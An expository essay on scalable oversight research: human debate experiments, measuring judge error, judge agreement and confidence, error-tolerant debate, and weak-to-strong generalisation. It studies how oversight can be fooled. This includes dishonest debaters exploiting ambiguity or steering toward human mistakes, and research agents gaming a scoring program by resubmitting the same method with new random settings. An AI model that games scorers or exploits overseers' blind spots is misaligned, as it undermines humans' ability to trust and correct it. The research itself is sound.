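In an all-human debate, two people stand in for AI debaters and argue for different answers, and a third person picks the winner. The experiment requires no model training, so a psychologist with no background in machine learning can run it. Software designers use a similar method, the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person does the work of a program that doesn't exist yet, though Irving and Askell would not hide the debaters.

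Irving and Askell want each experiment to test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. A win by an honest debater doesn't establish this, because the opponent may have lied badly. Most people have little practice at defending a false claim for an hour, but an AI system trained to win debates may do it fluently. Researchers can let debaters practise and keep only the successful ones, but they may need to find and train new debaters when the task changes, and they can't rule out the existence of a better liar. Irving and Askell worry most that weak liars will make an unsafe method look safe.

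Researchers doing this work can intervene more freely than most social scientists, because a developer only needs good judgements from somebody, whereas a psychologist, for example, usually wants to know how people behave in ordinary life and tries not to disturb them. The researchers can train the judges, change the rules or exclude the worst judges, as long as excluding them does not create a new bias.

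AI systems can now debate, but studying long debates still requires human debaters. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models' accuracy decays after a few turns of adversarial argument. People can argue for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points.

### What makes a good test question

Irving and Askell list nine conditions for a test question. The table applies seven of them to a possible experiment in which two pharmacists debate whether a patient can take ibuprofen with a particular blood-pressure tablet, and a layperson judges the debate.

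| Condition | Reason for it | The ibuprofen debate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the answer | Otherwise they cannot mark the judge right or wrong | Yes, from reference books |
| A wrong answer is plausible | Otherwise honesty wins however poor the judge is | Yes, many people think the drug is harmless |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise researchers could simply ask the judge | Yes |
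| A full proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise the honest debater just writes it out | Probably not, because one line of the leaflet may settle it |
| The judge can check some facts | Otherwise it is one person's word against another's | Only if she can see a leaflet or textbook |
| The liar has no "tells" | An AI system would not blush or hesitate | Only if the judge reads a transcript |
| There are enough questions and people | A few debates could go either way by chance | Difficult, because pharmacists' time is expensive |

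Ideally, a question should also test a known bias and resemble the work that people will want from AI, but neither is essential.

Some of these conditions conflict. A question with a well-established answer often has a short proof, or a page that states the answer. The researchers could stop the pharmacists from quoting the leaflet, but then the layperson might have nothing to check. Irving and Askell give the extreme case of a coin toss that only the debaters have seen, which no judge could settle.

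Knowing a subject well is also different from being able to lie about it well. Pharmacists spend their careers trying to tell people the truth about medicines, so they may be bad at defending a false answer. Irving and Askell suggest that lawyers, politicians and philosophers may be exceptions.

To test for bias, researchers could repeat the experiment with White-sounding and African American-sounding names and add a debate about each résumé, to see whether employers drop the prejudice once someone points it out. But those employers would know that they were in an experiment, unlike the original ones. Questions about gambles are easier to score. One of Irving and Askell's examples offers a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. The gamble pays $2.20 on average, and the honest debater can show that in one line, which leaves the dishonest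 debater with few plausible arguments.

Measuring a judge's error rate precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose a judge accepts about 60% of wrong answers. To estimate that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers need her verdicts on about 370 wrong answers. If they want separate rates for medicine, law and computer code, they need about 370 for each.

### Informal trials with people

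The game in which two debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal a single pixel to the judge, meets many of these conditions. The supply of photographs is endless, the debaters can see the answer, and the judge can check the revealed pixel. In the published example, the honest player marks a dog's floppy ear, and the liar claims that part of the same patch is a cat's pointed ear. The honest player then asks why there is brick where the rest of the cat's head should be. They briefly dispute whether the animal is behind or in front of the bricks, and the liar gives up. But the judge can easily expose a human liar by demanding quick answers, and the game has little to do with any decision people would want help with.

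Irving and Askell also describe debates between experts at OpenAI, with laypeople as judges. One was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fairly quickly without random choices. BPP contains those it can solve fairly quickly with random choices, if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. Most experts think the classes are equal, but the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The debaters had written most of the transcript without involving the judge, so that their manner wouldn't reveal who was lying. As a result, the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding.

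In the next trial the judge could interrupt. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, which means deciding whether any combination of true and false inputs makes a circuit's output true. The liar said a circuit with N inputs takes about N² steps. The honest debater said the number of steps probably grows exponentially, to at least roughly 2^(N/10). For 1,000 inputs, the liar's formula gives a million steps and the honest debater's gives more than 10^30.

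Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false. The liar described an algorithm, and the honest debater asked exactly which operation it used. The honest debater then quoted a sentence stating that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to 1, and showed that the liar's numbers did not. The liar replied that a later measurement would correct the total. The honest debater answered that the laws of physics have to hold at every moment, and the debate reached its 3,000-word limit.

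In a debate that Irving and Askell present as an illustration, not data, every judge chose the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. This is encouraging but very thin evidence, because all the judges assessed the same debate. The question also has no proven answer, so "correct" meant what experts believe.

OpenAI followed these trials with a longer series in the second half of 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

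The researchers first showed debates to workers from an online marketplace, who rushed. They then tried intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. New rules made the debaters concentrate on one disputed claim at a time, and the dishonest ones began to exploit ambiguity instead. When a claim has to fit into 250 characters, a debater can later give it whatever meaning is most convenient.

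The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy cannot know what the opponent has said since, and if their answers conflict, the debater shows both to the judge. People cannot be copied, so the researchers approximated this with teams of two. Cross-examination seemed to help, but the team then encountered obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to this problem. The experiments were still useful because they revealed a serious fault in debate before any AI system could debate well enough to exploit it.

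The team also learned that a "known answer" can be less certain than it seems. Videos show what a falling slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues did not realise that several other questions were underspecified, and that their "wrong" answers were fairly reasonable, until they were preparing the dishonest arguments.

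### Seven questions about judges

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to answer seven questions:

1. How well do people judge without any training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can people learn to judge better?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer best?
6. Can rules make a debate easier to judge?
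7. How can people judge better together?

Psychologists have documented many errors that untrained judges make. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, the proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention *context effects*, in which an irrelevant extra option changes which of two others people prefer, and *anchoring*, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. They say that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. The contractors who trained InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so an experimenter could easily test for context effects by adding a poor answer to a batch and checking whether the order of the others changed.

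The best precedent for identifying good judges is a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran for five university teams from 2011 to 2015. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that thousands of people made over a million forecasts. A typical question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score.

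The Good Judgment Project, co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won a forecasting tournament with volunteers from all over the world. Its most accurate forecasters, the *superforecasters*, stayed accurate for years. This persistence matters because some people in any large group will do well by luck. If 100 people guess the answers to 20 two-option questions, about two of them will get at least 15 right. If a researcher then chose those two as expert judges, they would be expected to get only about 50% right on the next test.

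About 1,600 people entered the first two years of the forecasting tournament, and according to *Compromising improves forecasting* the organisers assigned them to different forms of training, teamwork and tracking of their skill. Irving and Askell report that brief training in probability still improved forecasts one to two years later. They hope that similar research could find, train or assemble "superjudges".

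A weakness of the analogy is that forecasters eventually find out what happened, whereas judges of hard-to-supervise questions do not. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, says that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback and what kind they get, and that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated. Researchers would have to select and train superjudges on questions with known answers, so the third question on the list is crucial. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between subjects, but they think skill at weighing arguments might transfer where knowledge does not.

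Wording can affect how well people answer. Irving and Askell suggest stating probabilities as frequencies, because people may reason better about "30 patients in every 100" than about a 30% chance. They are less sure that calm, factual statements in a debate are easier to judge than emotional ones, and allow that the opposite could be true.

Judges may also get useful evidence from how an argument is delivered. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from tone, confidence and crispness, even without expertise of their own. It asks whether AI systems give off similar signals. Training on human feedback could easily make such signals unreliable, since a model rewarded for sounding trustworthy will learn to sound that way whether or not it is right.

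### How people judge together

Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If the two disagreed, they talked and then gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight were more accurate together than their better member was alone, even when nobody told them which answers had been right, but pairs with very different eyesight were less accurate than their better member.

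A simple model explains both results. It assumes that people tell each other how confident they are and treat each other's confidence as equally trustworthy. If *s₁* and *s₂* measure how well each person can detect the patch, the pair's joint score is

(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

Two people who each score 1 reach 1.41 together. If one scores 1 and the other 0.3, they reach only 0.92, because the pair sometimes accepts the weaker one's answer when that person is wrongly confident. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one scores at least 41% of what the better one does.

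Larger groups can gain more from talking. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live crowd of more than 5,000 people for numerical facts, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People then formed groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everybody's individual answers. Discussion did not help the judges in Carro and colleagues' study of false beliefs, perhaps because a group can talk members out of an absurd number more easily than out of a belief most of them share.

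UK AISI suggests that developers could use confidence in training by giving less weight to choices that a judge was unsure about, or to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The form of assistance may affect how well calibrated judges are. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the experiment with New York University debaters, reports that judges were better calibrated after debates than after questioning a single expert.

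Confidence weighting can also reduce accuracy. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Asher Koriat took the answer of the more confident member of each pair. This improved accuracy on questions that most people got right but reduced it on questions that most people got wrong, because on those questions the people with the wrong answer were more confident. A developer who applied this method to the ibuprofen question would reinforce the popular misconception.

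### Why accuracy alone misleads

Researchers have to decide how to score the judges, whatever method they use. Suppose three judges see the same 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and each gives the correct verdict 65% of the time.

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy in this test | Accuracy if 90% of answers are right | Accuracy if 10% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
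| Lenient | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% | 85% | 45% |
| Middling | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Strict | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 65% | 45% | 85% |

The lenient judge accepts 60% of wrong answers, and the strict judge accepts 10%. Their accuracy also depends on how many of the answers they see are right. If a model improves until 90% of its answers are right, the lenient judge's accuracy rises to 85%, although she still accepts the same share of wrong answers. A developer who tracked only accuracy might conclude that human oversight was getting better.

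Psychologists have a standard way to separate skill from leniency, called *signal detection theory*. It measures skill as

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The lenient and strict judges both have a d′ of 1.03, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong, and the middling judge is worse, at 0.77. The difference matters in practice. Instructions or bonuses may be enough to make a lenient judge stricter, but the middling judge needs more knowledge or better help.

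An overall false positive rate can also mislead, because it averages over different kinds of question. A judge who accepts 60% of wrong answers overall might accept 20% of wrong answers about opening hours and all wrong answers about drug interactions. The developer needs the rate for each kind of question to know which ones she should not judge.

### Agreement is not accuracy

When researchers have no answer key, they often report how much judges agree with each other. High agreement shows that the judges are responding to something consistent, but not necessarily to correctness.

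*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both panels were reliable by the usual standards. For example, one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' (0.01 to 0.07).

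The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary was about, and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had written it. The experts' ratings did vary between systems. So the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but their ratings were useless for finding out which system wrote the best summaries. This does not prove the experts were right. The experts had seen each other's scores before their second round of rating, so the two panels differed in procedure as well as skill.

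The same problem affects AI judges, because developers usually test them by measuring their agreement with people. Narayanan's largest AI judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, so a developer could describe it as well validated or worthless, depending on whose ratings he used. Using a model 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowdworkers near zero. If the human ratings contain a systematic error, an AI judge that repeats the error will score better than one that avoids it.

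Another problem is that combining ratings into a single score hides disagreement among the raters. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) call this the "ground-truth illusion" in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They re-examined three sets of human ratings that researchers had used to test AI judges of software work. In one set, six people had rated notes explaining code changes on a scale from 0 to 4, and at least two of them differed by two points or more on nearly half of the notes. Researchers usually treat the median rating as correct.

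AI judges can look better than people on disputed items because of how researchers make the comparison. They compare the AI judge with the panel's median, which is fairly stable, but compare people with other individuals, who vary more. They also select disputed items by looking for human disagreement, so people are bound to agree poorly on them. To make the comparison fairer, He and colleagues set aside one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the rest. Overall, the best AI judges then agreed with the panel less closely than a person did. On disputed summaries of code, a person put in the AI judge's place showed the same apparent advantage over the panel, so the advantage came from how researchers had chosen the items.

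### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Patterns of agreement can still reveal a judge's accuracy under certain assumptions. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate the error rates of doctors when nobody knew the patients' true condition. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Work out how often each judge errs by that standard.
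3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the figures settle.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. Let *c₁₂* be twice the share of questions on which judges 1 and 2 agree, minus 1, and likewise for the other pairs. If the judges err independently, judge 1's accuracy is

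½ × (1 + √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)).

For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for judges 1, 2 and 3, without anyone needing to know the correct answers. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement figures, so the researcher also has to assume that judges are right more often than not.

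The assumption that errors are independent fails on hard-to-supervise questions. In the earlier example, the judges are each right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the fifth that involve a misconception. Their real accuracy is 62%, but the formula gives 70%, because any two of them agree on 58% of the questions of each kind, as often as independent judges with 70% accuracy would. If one of the three is instead a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time on both kinds, the formula gives her only 77%, because it treats much of her disagreement with the misconception as error.

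AI judges break the assumption badly. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models about what short pieces of text imply. Measured by how far the models made the same mistakes, the panel was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, then *n* judges are worth

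n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 32 judges are worth 1.94 and a million are worth 2. Variety helps more than numbers. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones slightly raised the panel's accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues regard the combining of correlated evidence as an unsolved problem for scalable oversight in general, including debate.

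Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to get the right answer even when most people are wrong. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

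The method could work for ibuprofen. Suppose 70% of judges say that it is safe with every blood-pressure tablet, and on average they expect 90% of people to agree. The other 30% say that it is not, and expect 75% of people to think it safe. The average prediction for "safe" is then

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5%.

Only 70% said "safe", so "not safe" is the surprisingly popular answer.

The "surprisingly popular" method depends on some judges knowing the truth and also knowing that others do not. It could not have helped nineteenth-century physicists with the aether, because there was no informed minority yet. It can also favour a fringe belief. Suppose 15% of people believe a false rumour and expect 20% to share their view, while everyone else expects only 5% to believe it. The average prediction is about 7%, which is below the actual 15%, so the method selects the rumour, whereas a majority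 vote would have rejected it.

### The AI Security Institute's programme

UK AISI's agenda turns many of Irving and Askell's questions into projects. The Institute treats human feedback as a problem of *mechanism design*, which means choosing rules under which imperfect people produce good results. One project concerns how long judges should spend on each answer. In theory, they should decide quickly on very easy questions and on very hard ones, where more thought gains little, but nobody knows whether people judging AI answers do this. Another concerns whether people rely on an AI assistant too little or too much for its accuracy.

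The agenda also calls for human trials of methods that have been proposed but not yet tried, including prover-estimator debate. The Institute also wants someone to retest cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues found helpful but later human debates left out.

A separate group of projects concerns people who check the actions of AI agents for sabotage. These auditors may see almost nothing but harmless work, often in unfamiliar code, and it is hard to stay alert for a rare failure. Accuracy is a particularly bad measure of their performance because, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time.

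In 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, named five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- people's judgements are biased and change with the context
- their values differ and conflict
- they have too little time and attention to check everything
- they are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise
- they lack the expertise to verify many answers

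Irving co-wrote the paper, and much of the list resembles the reasons he and Askell gave in 2019 for why people answer questions wrongly. The list emphasises time and attention because AI agents now produce so much work. Working out what would have happened otherwise also matters more for agents, since a judge may need to know whether a clinic's records would have been safe if the agent had stopped. The list is broader than the Institute's agenda on systematic error, which assumes that every output has a quality that people could in principle know. That assumption fits questions about drug interactions better than questions about contested values.

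Not everyone thinks the field needs social scientists in general. *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a post by a computational cognitive scientist who had looked for work in the field, argues that people read too much into the title of Irving and Askell's paper. The post's author thinks the paper described a role for researchers with roughly a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science, who can program and have run large experiments. The post estimates that zero to two such jobs open each year. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind said the early interviews covered neural networks and coding, not research with human participants.

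This is a fair warning to an economist or anthropologist planning a career, but the number of jobs shows what AI organisations were willing to fund, not how much research was needed. Irving and Askell thought that training an advanced system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people, many of whom would need training and monitoring. The post also dates from Irving's time at DeepMind. He later joined the Institute, whose alignment team went on to run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme. Even so, Voudouris and colleagues wrote in their workshop proposal that cognitive science had so far played a limited role in building the most advanced systems.

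Irving left the Institute in 2026 and, with other members of its alignment team, helped found Resolution, a non-profit that studies the alignment of superintelligent AI. Resolution plans to focus on mathematical theory, related experiments and automating research. Its listed research areas include scalable oversight and game theory, but not social science.

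## Whether measured error rates carry over to questions without known answers

Researchers can measure how often judges go wrong only on questions with known answers, but developers need judges mainly for questions without them. For example, a study might find that laypeople accept 60% of wrong answers about drug interactions, because the researchers could look the interactions up. A developer who applies that rate to questions nobody can look up has to assume that people make mistakes about as often on those questions, and more tests on known answers cannot confirm that assumption.

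One way round the problem is to design oversight that still works when people are wrong, provided they are not wrong too often.

### A debate that allows for human error

In May 2025 Irving, then at the AI Security Institute, proposed building this idea into debate. His assumption is that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each possible question comes up. Nobody needs to know where the mistakes are. (If researchers do know that people misjudge drug interactions, say, they can deal with those questions separately.)

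In his version of debate, a proponent defends a statement and an opponent tries to refute it, until they reach questions simple enough for a person to answer. The new rule works like this:

1. The opponent picks a set of questions on which it rejects human answers.
2. The set may include at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, the opponent replaces the person's answer with any answer it likes.

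If people's mistakes fit within ε, the opponent can correct all of them, so the proponent cannot win with a false statement just because people are wrong about something. But the opponent can also overturn correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the proponent can win only with an argument that survives any changes within ε.

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, so the opponent may overturn 100 answers. The proponent claims that most of 1,000 patients' records show a rise in blood pressure after ibuprofen, and people read each record. If they find a rise in 700, the opponent can overturn 100 of those answers, but 600 remain and the proponent wins. If they find a rise in only 580, the opponent can cut the number to 480 and win. The proponent always loses with an argument that depends on a single record, because the opponent can overturn that one answer.

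In a real debate the set would be far too large to write down. Irving's solution, which borrows from cross-examination, is to save a copy of the opponent before the debate starts and ask the copy whether it rejects each question that comes up. The researchers reset the copy after every reply so that it cannot fit its answers to earlier ones, and they test it on questions drawn from μ to check that it doesn't reject more than it is allowed to. The difficulty is that the copy must have worked out its objections before anyone knows where the debate will lead.

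Later theory suggests that progress now depends on knowing more about how people err. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler method than prover-estimator debate for the same class of problems. It also proves that no method can improve on this one, in a technical sense, without further assumptions about human judgements.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

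Irving identified the choice of μ as a weak point in his own proposal. This distribution could describe the questions people ordinarily face or the questions trained debaters end up asking them, and the two could be extremely different. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters steer half of their queries into that 1%, then half of the human answers in the debates will be wrong. Debaters can learn to do this without a theory of human psychology, because training rewards whatever wins, and a dishonest debater wins where people are mistaken.

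Neither choice of μ solves the problem. If the researchers measure the allowance on ordinary questions, the opponent can correct every mistake, since the mistakes all fall within 1% of those questions. But it could also use the allowance on any other subject that narrow. Questions about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets are surely far less than 1% of what people ask, so the opponent could reject every human answer about them, and the proponent could not win even with a true claim. One reader of the proposal made the same point about computer programs. In a debate about whether a particular program ever stops, only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant, so the opponent can reject every relevant answer.

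If the researchers instead measure the allowance on the questions that come up in debates, the opponent can no longer override every answer on a subject while using so little of the allowance. But the 1% error rate came from ordinary questions, so it is then the wrong figure. With half of the answers wrong, an allowance of 1% would let the opponent correct one mistake in 50.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single system, takes the second approach. It defines a computation as robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it requests are wrong. This approach also seems better for experiments, because developers can always collect the questions that trained debaters ask, whereas nobody has a definitive list of ordinary questions. Developers would have to repeat the measurement as training continued, because the debaters would keep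 looking for new questions that people answer incorrectly.

Small error rates can also add up without any steering. If 100 independent judgements are each 99% reliable, an argument that needs all of them to be right is sound only 37% of the time, but one that survives up to five mistakes is sound more than 99.9% of the time. But the second figure assumes the errors are independent, and a single popular misconception could make 20 of the judgements wrong at once.

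Experiments so far have not tested the hard part of the problem. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a trial of a related method on 50 images of handwritten digits. The researchers picked images for which the robustness condition held, and the computation used random parts of each image rather than parts chosen by a debater trying to mislead. They present the trial as a proof of concept, and it does not show how often real questions meet the condition.

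### Whether anyone can check the assumption

Another reader asked Irving how an experiment could verify ε, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers to check people's answers against. He gave two replies.

The first was to have specialists check a sample of the judge's answers. A team of specialists with plenty of time will sometimes get better answers than an ordinary judge, so researchers could draw questions from μ and see how often the two differ. To be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 questions without a single mistake. The team's own error rate would also have to be lower than the rate it was checking, so a team that is wrong 2% of the time could not certify a rate of 1%. The comparison would also miss any mistake that the specialists share with the judge. In 1880, for example, a panel of eminent physicists would have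 agreed with ordinary physicists that the aether existed.

Irving also suggested that a developer could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful results, then lower it slightly. He was not enthusiastic about this. The procedure finds the largest margin for error that still allows useful results, which may be smaller than the margin people's mistakes require.

Other formal methods also depend on an error rate that somebody has to find separately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that mathematical work on debate usually treats human judgements as the definition of what is correct. Its own method allows for people who make mistakes while checking a claim, but the guarantee depends on two figures that each user must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

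### Experts in place of the truth

Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to practise on substitutes for questions without known answers. They suggest, for example, using tasks that experts can judge well but laypeople cannot, and treating the experts' verdicts as ground truth, as in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment.

Such experiments can show that an aid fails. If debate cannot help a layperson reach a pharmacist's conclusion about ibuprofen, it is unlikely to help the pharmacist with a question beyond her own knowledge. A success is harder to interpret, because somebody already knew how to correct the layperson's mistake, and the debaters could draw on textbooks that contain the correction. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate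 it. Human string theorists might likewise be unable to evaluate research by a superhuman system.

The scoring also penalizes any aid that makes laypeople more accurate than the experts. If the experts are right on 95 of 100 questions, a layperson who reproduces all their verdicts scores 100%, while one who gets every question right scores 95%.

Expert verdicts can also be unstable. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models match individual experts' evaluations of proposals. Some experts were much harder to match than others, and giving the model an expert's stated criteria and reasoning did not always help, which suggests that the experts could not fully put their standards into words. The experts' judgements also changed over time. The models matched them better on qualities that depended on the proposal's content than on those that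 required outside knowledge or a judgement of value. Expert verdicts are therefore most useful in place of known answers on fairly factual questions, although other questions need such a substitute more.

### Research that is already finished

The other suggestion from Bowkis and colleagues is to use research that finished after a model's training data ends. Nobody knew the result when the research began, and although it is known now, the model was not trained on it.

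In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked a language model which idea had worked better in the published tests. Five specialists also judged each of 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model, a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

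On average, 75.1% of the specialists agreed with their group's majority, which the paper compares to the agreement between conference reviewers. This is only weak evidence of a shared misconception, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Most of these specialists were probably close to guessing on most pairs. They often chose wrongly on a set of pairs in which the idea with more complicated mathematics had done worse, which hints at a more systematic error. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also rough, since 64.4% and 48.9% of 45 pairs differ by only seven pairs.

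Skill learned on known outcomes carried over to outcomes that were unknown at the time. With special training, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 later pairs and 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, while leading models without that training did no better than chance. But these were new questions of a familiar kind, and experiments could settle all of them.

Experts in *SciPredict* predicted experimental results correctly about 20% of the time, but their accuracy ranged from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The average would have been a poor guide to their accuracy at either extreme. If experts could judge equally well which of their answers to uncheckable questions were likely to be right, a developer could trust those answers and discard the rest. However, scientists regularly see how experiments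 in their field turn out, while people judging uncheckable questions get no such feedback.

Finished research is also a biased sample of research questions, since it leaves out those that nobody has managed to settle. The supply of finished research that a model hasn't seen also shrinks as newer models are trained on newer papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some experiments on weaker models whose training data ends earlier.

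### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer could also train a system where people judge well and hope that what it learns carries over to questions where they do not. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A weak model plays the part of the human judge. Its answers, including the wrong ones, are all that a stronger model gets to learn from. The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*,

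(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on the true answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. Theorists have since suggested that the stronger model may represent more than its supervisor can, face tighter limits on how closely it fits the training data, or stop training before it has absorbed all of the supervisor's mistakes.

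The last explanation may not hold if people replace the small model as supervisor, because it requires the supervisor's mistakes to take longer to learn than the truth. A large language model has been trained on so much human writing that it may learn the popular belief about ibuprofen as easily as the facts. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a mathematical model, that training on a supervisor's biased labels does not generally lead to the right answer, however many labels there are.

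Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the strong model often ended up less accurate than its weak supervisors when the questions differed from those the supervisors had learned on. They got much better results by using several supervisors and learning how much to trust each one.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the most impressive recovery so far. Two researchers spent a week adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' two best methods also worked on mathematics and programming, while the other carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on a full-sized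 commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against those answers. They used the scores to decide what to try next, and some exploited the scoring by resubmitting the same method with different random settings. Hard-to-supervise questions have no known correct answers to score against. The agents' method might still be useful there, but the 97% doesn't show that it would be.

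Earlier studies disagreed about whether models that learn from easy questions improve on hard ones. One found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones, while another found that this held for reward models but not reliably for the models that answer. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, based on the results of thousands of models, and then trained models on one level at a time. The benefit was largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Some models did worse on distant levels than they had with no training.

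They also found that the difficulty people assign to a question, such as its school grade, was a poor guide to whether models would get it wrong. A developer who trains a system on questions that seem easy to people may therefore misjudge how far it has to generalise.

The form of a question matters as well as its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most kinds of training on simple planning problems improved models' performance on longer ones. On problems that presented the same procedure in a different form, performance barely changed or got worse, although two-stage training restored much of the improvement.

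All of these experiments share a limitation, which is that a difficult problem is not necessarily hard to supervise. A long planning problem is difficult, but a program can check the plan. The ibuprofen question is easy for anyone with the leaflet, but it still misleads most of the judges. A system could learn to handle longer problems without learning anything about where people's judgement fails.

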